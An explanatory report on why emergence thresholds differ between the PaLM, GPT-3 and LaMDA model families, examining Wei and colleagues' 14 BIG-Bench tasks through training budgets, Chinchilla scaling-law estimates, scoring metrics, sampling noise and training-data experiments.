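# Why emergence thresholds differ between model families: PaLM 62B, GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B

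## What Wei and colleagues reported about PaLM 62B, GPT-3 and LaMDA

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers usually state its size as its number of parameters (N), the values that training adjusts. Developers tend to build families of models that differ in size but share largely the same data, architecture and training procedure. Within a family, prediction error falls in a regular way as the models grow, and researchers describe this trend with fitted formulas called scaling laws. But on some tasks, every small model in a family scores no better than guessing, while a larger one does clearly better.

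In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. A family's emergence threshold on a given task is the scale at which it first scores clearly above chance. Different families often cross this threshold at quite different scales, so scale alone does not determine when an ability emerges.

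"Scale" can mean the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), which are the word pieces a model trains on, or training compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, C is roughly 6 × N × D. Wei and colleagues mostly plot scores against compute. In most families compute and parameters rise together, so the curves look much the same either way, but they warn that no single number captures scale. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its Gopher model but took similar compute to train.

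Much of their evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks for testing language models. The models were tested with few-shot prompting, in which a few solved examples (two for the paper's BIG-Bench curves) come before the question and the model gets no further training. Near-random performance means a score no better than guessing, or close to zero when the model has to write its own answer.

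### The 14 tasks

Wei and colleagues report that PaLM 62B performs above random on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B perform near random, even though PaLM 62B has fewer parameters and used less training compute. They conclude that scale "is not the only factor in emergence". The number after each model's name is its parameter count in billions. GPT-3 is OpenAI's model family from 2020. LaMDA is a Google family built for dialogue, and PaLM is a later, general-purpose Google family in three sizes (8B, 62B and 540B).

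They give these figures for the models involved (the last column is simple division):

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Compute relative to PaLM 62B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 175B | 300B | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1.08 |
| LaMDA 137B | 137B | 674B | 5.54 × 10²³ | 1.91 |
| PaLM 62B | 62B | 780B | 2.90 × 10²³ | 1.00 |
| PaLM 8B | 8B | 780B | 3.74 × 10²² | 0.13 |

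PaLM 62B has about a third of GPT-3's parameters but only 8% less compute, because Google trained it on 2.6 times as many tokens. It has 45% of LaMDA 137B's parameters and 52% of its compute. PaLM 62B is therefore much smaller than LaMDA on both measures, but much smaller than GPT-3 only in parameters, which matters a good deal for how surprising the result is.

The 14 tasks involve more wordplay and reading than calculation. Two deal with metaphors (metaphor understanding and metaphor boolean, to use their BIG-Bench names), and four are puzzles (odd one out, emoji movie, logic grid puzzle and linguistics puzzles). Three test reading and question answering (parsinlu qa, which is in Persian, disambiguation qa and gre reading comprehension). The other five are cryptonite, goal step wikihow, anachronisms, conceptual combinations and ascii word recognition. In emoji movie, the model has to name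 a film from a string of emojis, according to the DeepLearning.AI news summary *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*. Metaphor boolean, judging by its name, consists of yes-or-no questions about metaphors.

### How the authors labelled the tasks

Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Counting the names in their lists gives 58 tasks on which scores rise smoothly with scale, 67 emergent tasks, and 45 flat tasks, on which no model beats chance. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups, for example because the task has too few questions or because scores do not correlate with scale. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with some PaLM model. The 14 tasks are among those 42.

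Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks without a fixed cutoff for "near-random" performance. They acknowledge that this makes the "emergent" label potentially subjective, but argue that any numerical rule would only have encoded the same subjective choices. Two of them went through the tasks together and labeled a task emergent if both confidently agreed that it was. That seems reasonable for a survey meant mainly to collect examples. It is a weaker basis for a claim about three particular models, because a score slightly above chance could be classified either way.

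Readers also can't check the line from the paper, because the appendix on PaLM 62B gives only two sentences of explanation and the 14 task names, with no scores, chance levels or error bars. PaLM 62B may have beaten chance by three points or by thirty. The underlying results are public, however. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 records from the BIG-Bench repository, covering PaLM, GPT-3 and several other families.

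The labels can be rough. Wei and colleagues class the logical arguments task as emergent with the earlier models, but it has only 32 questions, so two or three lucky answers move the score by 6 to 9 points. They mention the small sample as a possible source of noise. An early version of the paper puts the task's threshold at LaMDA 68B, while *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list on Wei's website, puts it at LaMDA 137B. The threshold for word unscrambling differs in the same way. Neither task is on the list of 14, but the same kind of judgment produced that list.

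### Which models "LaMDA" means

Wei and colleagues list 13 LaMDA models, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, and cite *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) as their source. That paper describes only three models, with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters, so the other ten must come from somewhere else.

The most likely answer is BIG-G, the name used for Google's in-house models in the BIG-Bench records. Ye and colleagues list BIG-G as a family of models with 2M to 137B parameters, a corpus of 2.8 trillion tokens, relative attention and a gated-GELU activation function (two details of the network's design), trained on TPUv3 chips. Thoppilan and colleagues report the same details for LaMDA and put the corpus at 2.81 trillion tokens, far more than any of the models was trained on. The DeepLearning.AI summary describes BIG-G as "based on LaMDA". Another small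 clue is that Wei and colleagues plot LaMDA's results at two sampling temperatures, 0 (the model always picks its most probable next token) and 1, and the BIG-G records come in the same two versions.

Older Google papers help explain the difference in names. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, tested a set of unnamed models with up to 137B parameters. Their pre-training data came to 2.97 billion documents and 2.81 trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000, exactly the figures in the LaMDA paper. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, used models from 2 million parameters upwards and identified them as the ones Austin and colleagues had used. Wei and colleagues reproduce the results from *Show Your Work* and label the model LaMDA. The independent writer Gwern, who indexes these papers under the title *Google LaMDA LLM*,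 reports that Google did not allow its researchers to name the model at the time.

The token counts also agree reasonably well. Thoppilan and colleagues trained their 8B model for 521,000 steps of 256,000 tokens each, or about 133 billion tokens, and Wei and colleagues report 132 billion for an 8.6B model. For the 137B model, the LaMDA paper gives a rounded figure of 3 million steps, or about 770 billion tokens, compared with 674 billion in the table above. Rounding could explain the difference, since 674 billion tokens correspond to 2.6 million steps.

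The evidence that Wei's LaMDA is BIG-G is circumstantial, but the inference looks fairly safe. If it is right, the BIG-G records contain the LaMDA scores used in the comparison, and the LaMDA paper's account of its training data applies to the model that PaLM 62B outperformed.

### Other thresholds that differ between families

The emergence threshold also differs between GPT-3 and LaMDA on a BIG-Bench arithmetic task made up of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score is close to zero in the smaller models and jumps at 13B parameters. LaMDA's score jumps only at 68B, about five times as many parameters (the model table lists 69B, presumably for the same model).

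Some of the difference in thresholds may come from the gaps between model sizes. The next GPT-3 model below 13B has 6.7B parameters, and the next LaMDA model below 68B has 29B, so each threshold is known only to lie within an interval. The two intervals are far apart in parameters but meet in compute, because GPT-3 13B and LaMDA 29B each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs to train. Even with equal compute, GPT-3 13B could do the arithmetic and LaMDA 29B could not. OpenAI had trained a smaller model on more than twice as many tokens, 300 billion against 132 billion. In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a summary for Google's research blog, Wei and Tay (2022) remark in passing that the scale of emergence can differ between tasks and between models.

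On his website, Wei lists the emergent tasks by the model that first showed each ability. He credits the same 14 tasks to PaLM 62B (which he calls 64B) and three more to PaLM 8B: auto debugging, sufficient information, and parsinlu reading comprehension. According to the paper's classification, all earlier models had scored near random on these three. This is the most lopsided comparison, because PaLM 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3 175B's parameters and used about an eighth of its training compute.

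However, Google tested no PaLM smaller than 8B, so nobody has seen a smaller one fail at these three tasks. The near-random scores behind the label "emergent" all come from other model families. PaLM's threshold might be 7B or 500M, or its scores might rise gradually with no threshold. The evidence is slightly better for the 14 tasks, since Wei's sorting implies that PaLM 8B did not manage them, but this only places the threshold somewhere between 8B and 62B.

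PaLM 62B's advantage was also limited to certain tasks. On another 25 tasks, PaLM 62B, GPT-3 and LaMDA all scored near random, and only PaLM 540B, which was trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, scored above chance.

### What the authors claimed and what they suggested

If the labels are right, a model with fewer parameters and less compute did something that two larger models could not. This shows that scale is not the only factor, whatever the reason PaLM did better. Wei and colleagues had already made this point right after their definition, where they write that the scale at which an ability emerges is not a fixed property of that ability, and that better data might lower it. The early version of the paper supported the point with a different example, a 20B Google model called UL2. It roughly matched GPT-3 175B on a set of language-understanding tests with a fifth of the compute,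 potentially because its developers had trained it to restore damaged text as well as to predict the next word.

Wei and colleagues are much more tentative about why PaLM did better. They suggest two potential reasons, which are high-quality training data, including more multilingual text and code than LaMDA had, and differences in architecture, such as PaLM's practice of splitting numbers into single digits. They tested neither. They write that there is "not an empirical study ablating every difference" between PaLM 62B and the earlier models, because it would take too much computing. Ablating a difference means training the model again with that one feature changed and checking whether the score changes. PaLM 62B differs from the other two models in data, token count and architecture, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

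The suggested causes also fit some of the 14 tasks better than others. Extra multilingual text could plausibly help with questions in Persian. Thoppilan and colleagues report that only 6.25% of LaMDA's training mixture was non-English web documents, while half was dialogue from public forums and 12.5% came from programming sites. It is much harder to see how digit splitting would help with emoji movie or the two metaphor tasks.

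The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about such guesses. GPT-3 175B stayed at chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can identify the intended meaning of a word in a sentence. OpenAI's researchers suggested that GPT-3's architecture and next-word training objective might explain the result, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM 62B, with nearly the same compute as GPT-3, also failed the test, but PaLM 540B passed. PaLM doesn't read in both directions either, so more scale was enough without the change of architecture.

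## What training budget and scoring can explain

PaLM 62B could have beaten GPT-3 and LaMDA because Google used its training compute better, or because the scoring made a small difference look large. Neither explanation requires better data or a better architecture. Published figures allow a rough check of both explanations.

### Spending the same compute differently

The compute figures for these models come from C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses the same method. For each token, the forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass takes twice as many operations, bringing the total to six per parameter. The estimate ignores the attention operation, which is typically less than 10% of the total. For PaLM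 62B, 6 × 62 billion × 780 billion gives 2.90 × 10²³ operations, matching the figure that Wei and colleagues list.

A developer can spend a given amount of compute on a large model and few tokens, or on a smaller model and more tokens. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, whereas most large models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. Their 70B Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat both the 280B Gopher and GPT-3 on a large range of tests, which shows that a smaller model can beat a larger one if it is trained for longer.

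Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the pre-training loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token (lower is better):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

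The table below applies the formula to the four models, using the parameter and token counts from Wei and colleagues. The losses were calculated for this report, not published by Google or OpenAI.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Parameter penalty | Token penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B | 4.9 | 0.066 | 0.200 | 1.96 |
| PaLM 62B | 12.6 | 0.087 | 0.192 | 1.97 |
| GPT-3 175B | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
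| PaLM 8B | 97.5 | 0.175 | 0.192 | 2.06 |

GPT-3 has the smallest parameter penalty of the four, but its short training outweighs this advantage. It would have needed about 500 billion training tokens, instead of 300 billion, to match PaLM 62B, so training budget can account for PaLM 62B beating GPT-3.

Training budget can't explain why PaLM 62B beat LaMDA, which had more than twice the parameters and was trained on only 14% fewer tokens. It also can't explain why PaLM 8B succeeded on three tasks, since that model clearly has the worst predicted loss.

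Even for GPT-3, this is only a possible explanation. A gap of 0.033 means that PaLM 62B would, on average, give the correct next token a probability about 3% higher in relative terms. The formula can't be used to determine whether that is enough to raise performance on 14 tasks above chance.

### How far to trust the formula

The constants come from DeepMind's own corpus and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable. This matters less here because the table compares only training budgets. It estimates how the four models would have ranked if DeepMind had trained them all in its own way.

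The amount of text in a token also varies, which is a more serious problem. Thoppilan and colleagues report that LaMDA's tokenizer turned 1.56 trillion words into 2.81 trillion tokens, or 1.8 tokens per word. If each PaLM token held about 27% more text than each LaMDA token, PaLM 62B would match LaMDA in the calculation.

The models are also far larger than those used to fit the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about a hundredth of PaLM 62B's compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the experiments and the predicted model grows.

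Other constants fit the original data better than the published ones. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β too coarsely, from 0.2849 to 0.28, and that their fitting program had stopped too early.

One symptom was that the original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The new fit implies about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it stays nearly constant as compute grows only if α and β are nearly equal, as they are in the new fit (α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658).

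There is also a fit to a different corpus, the public web collection C4, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Here are the predicted losses under each set of constants (again an original calculation):

| Model | Published constants | Unrounded constants | 2024 refit | C4 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B | 1.957 | 1.936 | 1.980 | 2.031 |
| PaLM 62B | 1.969 | 1.950 | 1.995 | 2.046 |
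| GPT-3 175B | 2.002 | 1.976 | 2.009 | 2.059 |
| PaLM 8B | 2.057 | 2.039 | 2.084 | 2.132 |

The order is the same in every column, but the refit shrinks PaLM 62B's lead over GPT-3 from 0.033 to 0.013, which makes budget a weaker explanation than the published constants imply. The refit is uncertain, because the standard error of B is more than 60% of its value. Uncertainty about E doesn't affect the comparison, because E is the same for every model and cancels out.

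### The dispute over LaMDA's token count

The conclusion about LaMDA depends on Wei and colleagues' report that it trained on 674 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list only 168 billion for the same model. With that number, LaMDA's predicted loss would be about 2.05, worse than GPT-3's, and training budget would easily explain why PaLM 62B did better. LaMDA's predicted loss would equal PaLM 62B's at about 540 billion tokens with the published constants, or 450 billion with the refit ones.

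The compute figure in Wei and colleagues' table can't settle this, since it is just 6ND with D set to 674 billion. But Thoppilan and colleagues report training LaMDA on 1,024 TPU-v3 chips for about 57.7 days, at "123 TFLOPS/sec with 56.5% FLOPS utilization" (a TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second). If each chip achieved 123 TFLOPS, the run covered about 760 billion tokens, which fits the 3 million training steps in the same paper. If 123 is instead the chip's maximum, and training reached 56.5% of it, the total is about 430 billion tokens.

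On either reading, 168 billion tokens looks much too low, because it would mean that each chip ran at only 27 TFLOPS. At 430 billion tokens, LaMDA's training budget would be roughly equal to PaLM 62B's, or slightly smaller. The token count from Wei and colleagues and the step count both suggest a higher number, so LaMDA probably did have the larger budget, though this is less certain than the tables make it look.

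### Whether the metric creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent jumps in ability come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model's chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. If an answer has five tokens and only an exact match counts, the score is about p⁵. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like an ability appearing from almost nothing. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. This calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false, but find that real curves have a similar shape.

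Multiple-choice accuracy hides progress in another way. A model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. The correct option's probability can therefore rise steadily without changing the score until it overtakes that of the most probable wrong option.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped under exact match but improved smoothly when the researchers counted the token edits needed to correct each answer. After generating more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

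They then computed an "emergence score" for each combination of task, metric and model family across BIG-Bench. The score compares the full range of the results with the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Using Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, which includes the 14 tasks, 4 of the 39 metrics did. Two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the listed abilities.

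That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use each metric. If most tasks use those two, then most emergent tasks will too, whether or not the metrics cause the apparent emergence. The stronger evidence is that LaMDA's jumps in multiple-choice grade disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

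Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM, the model that matters most here, so they have no comparable result for it. They also softened their claim about metric choice, from "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities" in the preprint to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the conference version.

### One metric, three models

Schaeffer's argument is about jumps within a model family, not the difference between families on the 14 tasks. BIG-Bench gives each task a preferred metric, so presumably all three models were scored the same way. A shared metric can't create a difference by itself, because two models that give the same answers with the same probabilities get the same score.

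Scoring can, however, make a small difference between models look like the difference between chance and above-chance performance. Suppose a test has two options per question, and a model's preference for the right option over the wrong one varies across questions in a bell curve centred on zero. That model scores 50%. A second model, whose curve is shifted towards the right answer by a quarter of a standard deviation, scores 60%. Someone sorting tasks by eye could easily label the first model near random and the second emergent.

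Training budget and scoring together could explain PaLM 62B's lead over GPT-3. PaLM 62B's longer training could have given it a small advantage, and the scoring could have magnified it. They can't explain its lead over LaMDA in the same way, because the budget calculation gives LaMDA the small advantage. Something else must have put PaLM 62B ahead of LaMDA on these tasks before the scoring could magnify its lead.

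Metrics can disagree about which model is better. LaMDA might have had a better Brier score than PaLM 62B on some of the 14 tasks but lower accuracy. Ruling this out would require graded scores for both models.

### Replies to the mirage argument

Wei and colleagues had already looked at graded measures for six tasks that LaMDA's larger models could do. On all six, the probability of the correct answer improved among smaller models whose accuracy was still near random. None of the six is among the 14 tasks, which LaMDA failed at every size. But the result suggests that a LaMDA model can score near random on a task and still have learned something useful for it.

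They also tried metrics that give partial credit on three tasks with written answers, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues object that some of these metrics are also sharp. BLEU, for example, compares sequences of up to four words, so it can give a correct three-word answer a score of zero.

Wei gave a fuller reply in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 doesn't help much in testing whether a model can add. He accepted that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict when the exact score will rise sharply, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. This is a good reason to care about exact scores, but it doesn't show that the underlying gap between PaLM 62B and the other two models was large.

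Du and colleagues make a more technical objection, to the Brier score itself. For each question, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Consider a four-option test on which each letter is correct equally often:

- A model that always puts 100% on A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5.
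- A model that always puts 25% on every option scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on a random answer has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 towards 0.75 may show only that larger models are less overconfident. Wei and colleagues noticed something similar in three of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks. The log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together at first, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities, and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose.

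Du and colleagues apply this to the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted, which have 2, 2, 4 and 5 options. They infer from the plotted values that Schaeffer's team divided each Brier score by the number of options, so guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model does better than that. If Du and colleagues are right about the division, the smooth curves are compatible with a real threshold.

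A poor Brier score can come from overconfidence as well as from lack of skill, though. A model that always puts 100% on one option and is right 40% of the time has a Brier score of 1.2, which is worse than uniform guessing, even though its accuracy is well above the 25% expected from chance. Neither accuracy nor the Brier score is enough alone to show whether LaMDA could do a task.

### Sampling noise

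Scores are also noisier when a task has fewer questions. With n independent questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model that guesses among four options, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 100 questions and about 8 with the 32 questions in the logical arguments task. Du and colleagues left out one BIG-Bench task, figure of speech detection, because its test set was too small and the results varied too much.

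Noise can hide an ability. On 100 four-option questions, a model with a true accuracy of 30% will on average score only about one standard error above chance. Exact match is worse, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

Noise can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, especially when researchers look through many tasks. GPT-3 and LaMDA scored near random on 87 BIG-Bench tasks. Of these, 42 emerged with PaLM and 45 stayed flat for every model. If PaLM 62B had been guessing on all 87, it would have scored at least two standard errors above chance on about 2 tasks by luck, and at least one standard error above on about 14.

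The match with the actual number of tasks is a coincidence, but it shows how much the count depends on the cutoff, and Wei and colleagues set no exact one. They required scores "substantially above random" and could see PaLM 540B's results on the same tasks, so they were probably stricter than a cutoff of one standard error would be. Noise may well explain a few of the 14 tasks, but is unlikely to explain most of them.

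## Experiments that vary or hold fixed one training factor

Training budget doesn't seem to explain why PaLM 62B beat LaMDA 137B. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM may have benefited from training on more multilingual text and code, and from design details such as digit splitting. Google's descriptions of the two models give a rough idea of which of these factors could matter for the 14 tasks. Later experiments changed one factor at a time, mostly on much smaller models.

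### Matching the suggested causes to the tasks

Digit splitting is the easiest factor to set aside because none of the 14 tasks tests arithmetic, although a few questions may involve dates or counting. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of the model, suspect that digit splitting helped PaLM 540B solve 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions.

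Two other features of PaLM's vocabulary fit the list better. It preserves all whitespace, and it splits unknown characters into bytes, so the model can still tell them apart. Judging by its name, ascii word recognition involves words drawn with keyboard characters, whose shapes depend on spacing. Emoji movie depends on telling emojis apart. A tokenizer that merged repeated spaces or turned rare emojis into one "unknown" symbol would make these tasks very hard for a model of any size. Thoppilan and colleagues describe LaMDA's tokenizer only as a 32,000-token vocabulary built with the SentencePiece library, so it is unclear whether it had this problem. GPT-3's tokenizer works on bytes and didn't have this problem, so the problem can't explain why GPT-3 failed.

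The table compares the two Google models (the last column is a judgment, based mainly on the task names).

| Feature | PaLM | LaMDA | Tasks it might affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English text | 22% | under 10% | parsinlu qa, perhaps linguistics puzzles |
| Code | 5%, from GitHub | 12.5%, from programming sites | perhaps logic grid puzzle |
| Dialogue | some, share not stated | 50%, from public forums | potentially many |
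| Numbers | one token per digit | not stated | none directly |
| Spaces and rare characters | preserved | not stated | ascii word recognition, emoji movie |

Multilingual data could plausibly explain the difference between model families on the Persian task, parsinlu qa. If the percentages of non-English text apply to training tokens, PaLM 62B was trained on about 170 billion non-English tokens, and LaMDA on at most 67 billion. Persian could be a tiny part of either figure. More data was not enough by itself, because PaLM 8B was trained on as much non-English text as PaLM 62B and still scored near random. Wei and colleagues conclude that this task required both PaLM's training data and 62B parameters.

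The claim that PaLM was trained on more code than LaMDA is doubtful. By the same arithmetic, PaLM 62B was trained on about 39 billion tokens of code, and LaMDA on about 84 billion tokens of what Thoppilan and colleagues call "code documents". PaLM's code came from GitHub, but LaMDA's documents came from "sites related to programming like Q&A sites, tutorials, etc", which contain a lot of ordinary prose. PaLM had more actual code if code made up less than about 46% of LaMDA's programming pages, which is quite possible but can't be confirmed from the published figures.

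LaMDA's large share of forum dialogue may be the largest difference, but Wei and colleagues don't mention it. Thoppilan and colleagues chose this mixture to make LaMDA good at conversation, and left its effect on other language tasks to future work. Their list of sources also has no separate entry for books, which PaLM's corpus included. A model trained on a smaller amount of edited prose might well be worse at GRE reading comprehension or metaphors. This is a guess, but it fits more of the 14 tasks than explanations based on code or digits do.

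### Experiments with the share of code

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested how code in the training data affects performance on BIG-Bench and other tests. They trained models with 374 million parameters on mixtures of English web text and GitHub code, with five runs per mixture. In one design, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code rose from 0 to 90%. In the other, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of English, plus added code that made up as much as half the total. To separate the effect of code from that of longer training, they also built English-only datasets of the same total lengths.

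More code improved arithmetic and tasks with structured output, such as translating a sentence into a logical formula. It could also harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. Many of the 14 tasks seem closer to the second group (naming a film from emojis takes knowledge of films), so extra code might have helped PaLM little on them. But each of the 132-billion-token runs used only about a thousandth of PaLM 62B's compute, and the effect could differ in a model large enough to do the tasks.

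Other studies give a similarly mixed picture:

- *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pools results from existing models and finds that 15–25% code is best for natural-language tasks, with some checks on 460M models. PaLM's 5% is well below that range.
- *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports on nine data mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. In 1B models, more code went with lower accuracy on two tests of physical common sense (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and higher accuracy on a test of social reasoning (0.51). With only nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.51 could easily be chance. The study also warns that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.
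- *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only 30% of the training mixture. About half of the tasks (14 of 27) responded detectably to the amount of their own data in the mixture.

Code in the training data looks like a weak explanation for PaLM 62B's lead on these tasks. The evidence for multilingual data is stronger, but it covers only one or two of the tasks and comes from comparing finished models that differ in many other ways.

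### Fixing everything except size and training length

Du and colleagues kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture the same, and varied only model size and the number of training tokens. Their corpus had four parts English to one part Chinese, and code made up 10% of the English part. They trained models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, from 300M to 6B parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

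Models with the same pre-training loss got about the same scores on 12 datasets, whatever their size, but models with the same training compute often did not. On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on these four.

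Du and colleagues still found the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. They also found tipping points on three BIG-Bench tasks. They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

This definition helps explain why thresholds in model size differ between families. Suppose all the models in a family train on the same number of tokens. Their loss then depends on the number of parameters N roughly as follows:

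L(N) = L∞ + (N0/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with that much training. N0 and α describe how quickly the loss approaches it as models grow. Suppose an ability appears once the loss falls to a threshold η, which has to be above L∞ for any model in the family to reach it. The condition is then:

(N0/N)^α ≤ η − L∞

Raising both sides to the power 1/α and solving for N gives the size threshold:

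N ≥ N0 × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

N0, α and L∞ depend on the family's data, architecture and training length, so two families can have different size thresholds even if the ability requires the same loss in both. Because of the exponent, small changes in the gap between η and L∞ can move the threshold a lot. With α = 0.34, doubling the gap makes the required model 7.7 times smaller.

For example, if an ability needs a loss of 2.00, the published Chinchilla constants imply that a family trained on 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3, would need about 195B parameters. A family trained on 780 billion tokens, like PaLM, would need only about 25B. GPT-3 175B would just miss the threshold, PaLM 62B would pass it, and PaLM 8B would fail. The 2.00 threshold is arbitrary and happens to separate these models, so the example illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence for it.

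The same calculation gives 31B parameters for a family trained on 674 billion tokens, so LaMDA 137B should have passed easily. However, the formula fits LaMDA's family poorly because Google trained most of the smaller LaMDA models on far fewer tokens. The calculation also assumes that all three families were trained on the same corpus and that a loss of 2.00 means the same thing in each.

Loss depends partly on the corpus and the tokenizer, so the loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to PaLM or LaMDA. Du and colleagues suggest testing different models on one public set of texts, with a correction for vocabulary size. That might not be enough, because they cite earlier research in which lower loss did not always mean better few-shot performance when the training corpus changed.

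### Changing the data, tokenizer or architecture

In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues studied how loss on general text relates to loss on test questions, and which training choices change that relation. They trained Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters, added models released by other developers, and analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints in total. Llama is a transformer, like PaLM and GPT-3, while Mamba is a state-space model, which is a very different design. For a given training setup, the two losses form a smooth curve when plotted against each other. If changing one factor moves the models onto a new curve, that factor changes how well models do on the test questions at a given loss on general text.

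Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer, or even switching the architecture from Llama to Mamba, had only a minor effect. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect.

Here are the losses they report for the same 417M Llama model after about 8 billion tokens from each of three corpora (lower is better):

| Training data | General text, average | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Five tests, average |
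|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.68 |

The first two models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, does far better on MMLU. The C4 model does slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Models with the same average loss can therefore differ widely on particular tasks, and a similar effect could have put PaLM 62B ahead of LaMDA on 14 tasks despite a similar or smaller training budget.

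The experiment makes data a more likely cause than architecture, but it doesn't test emergence, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer rather than whether a model beat chance. On one test, ARC-Challenge, Mamba's loss kept following the curve although its accuracy never rose above chance. Their models were also far smaller than PaLM.

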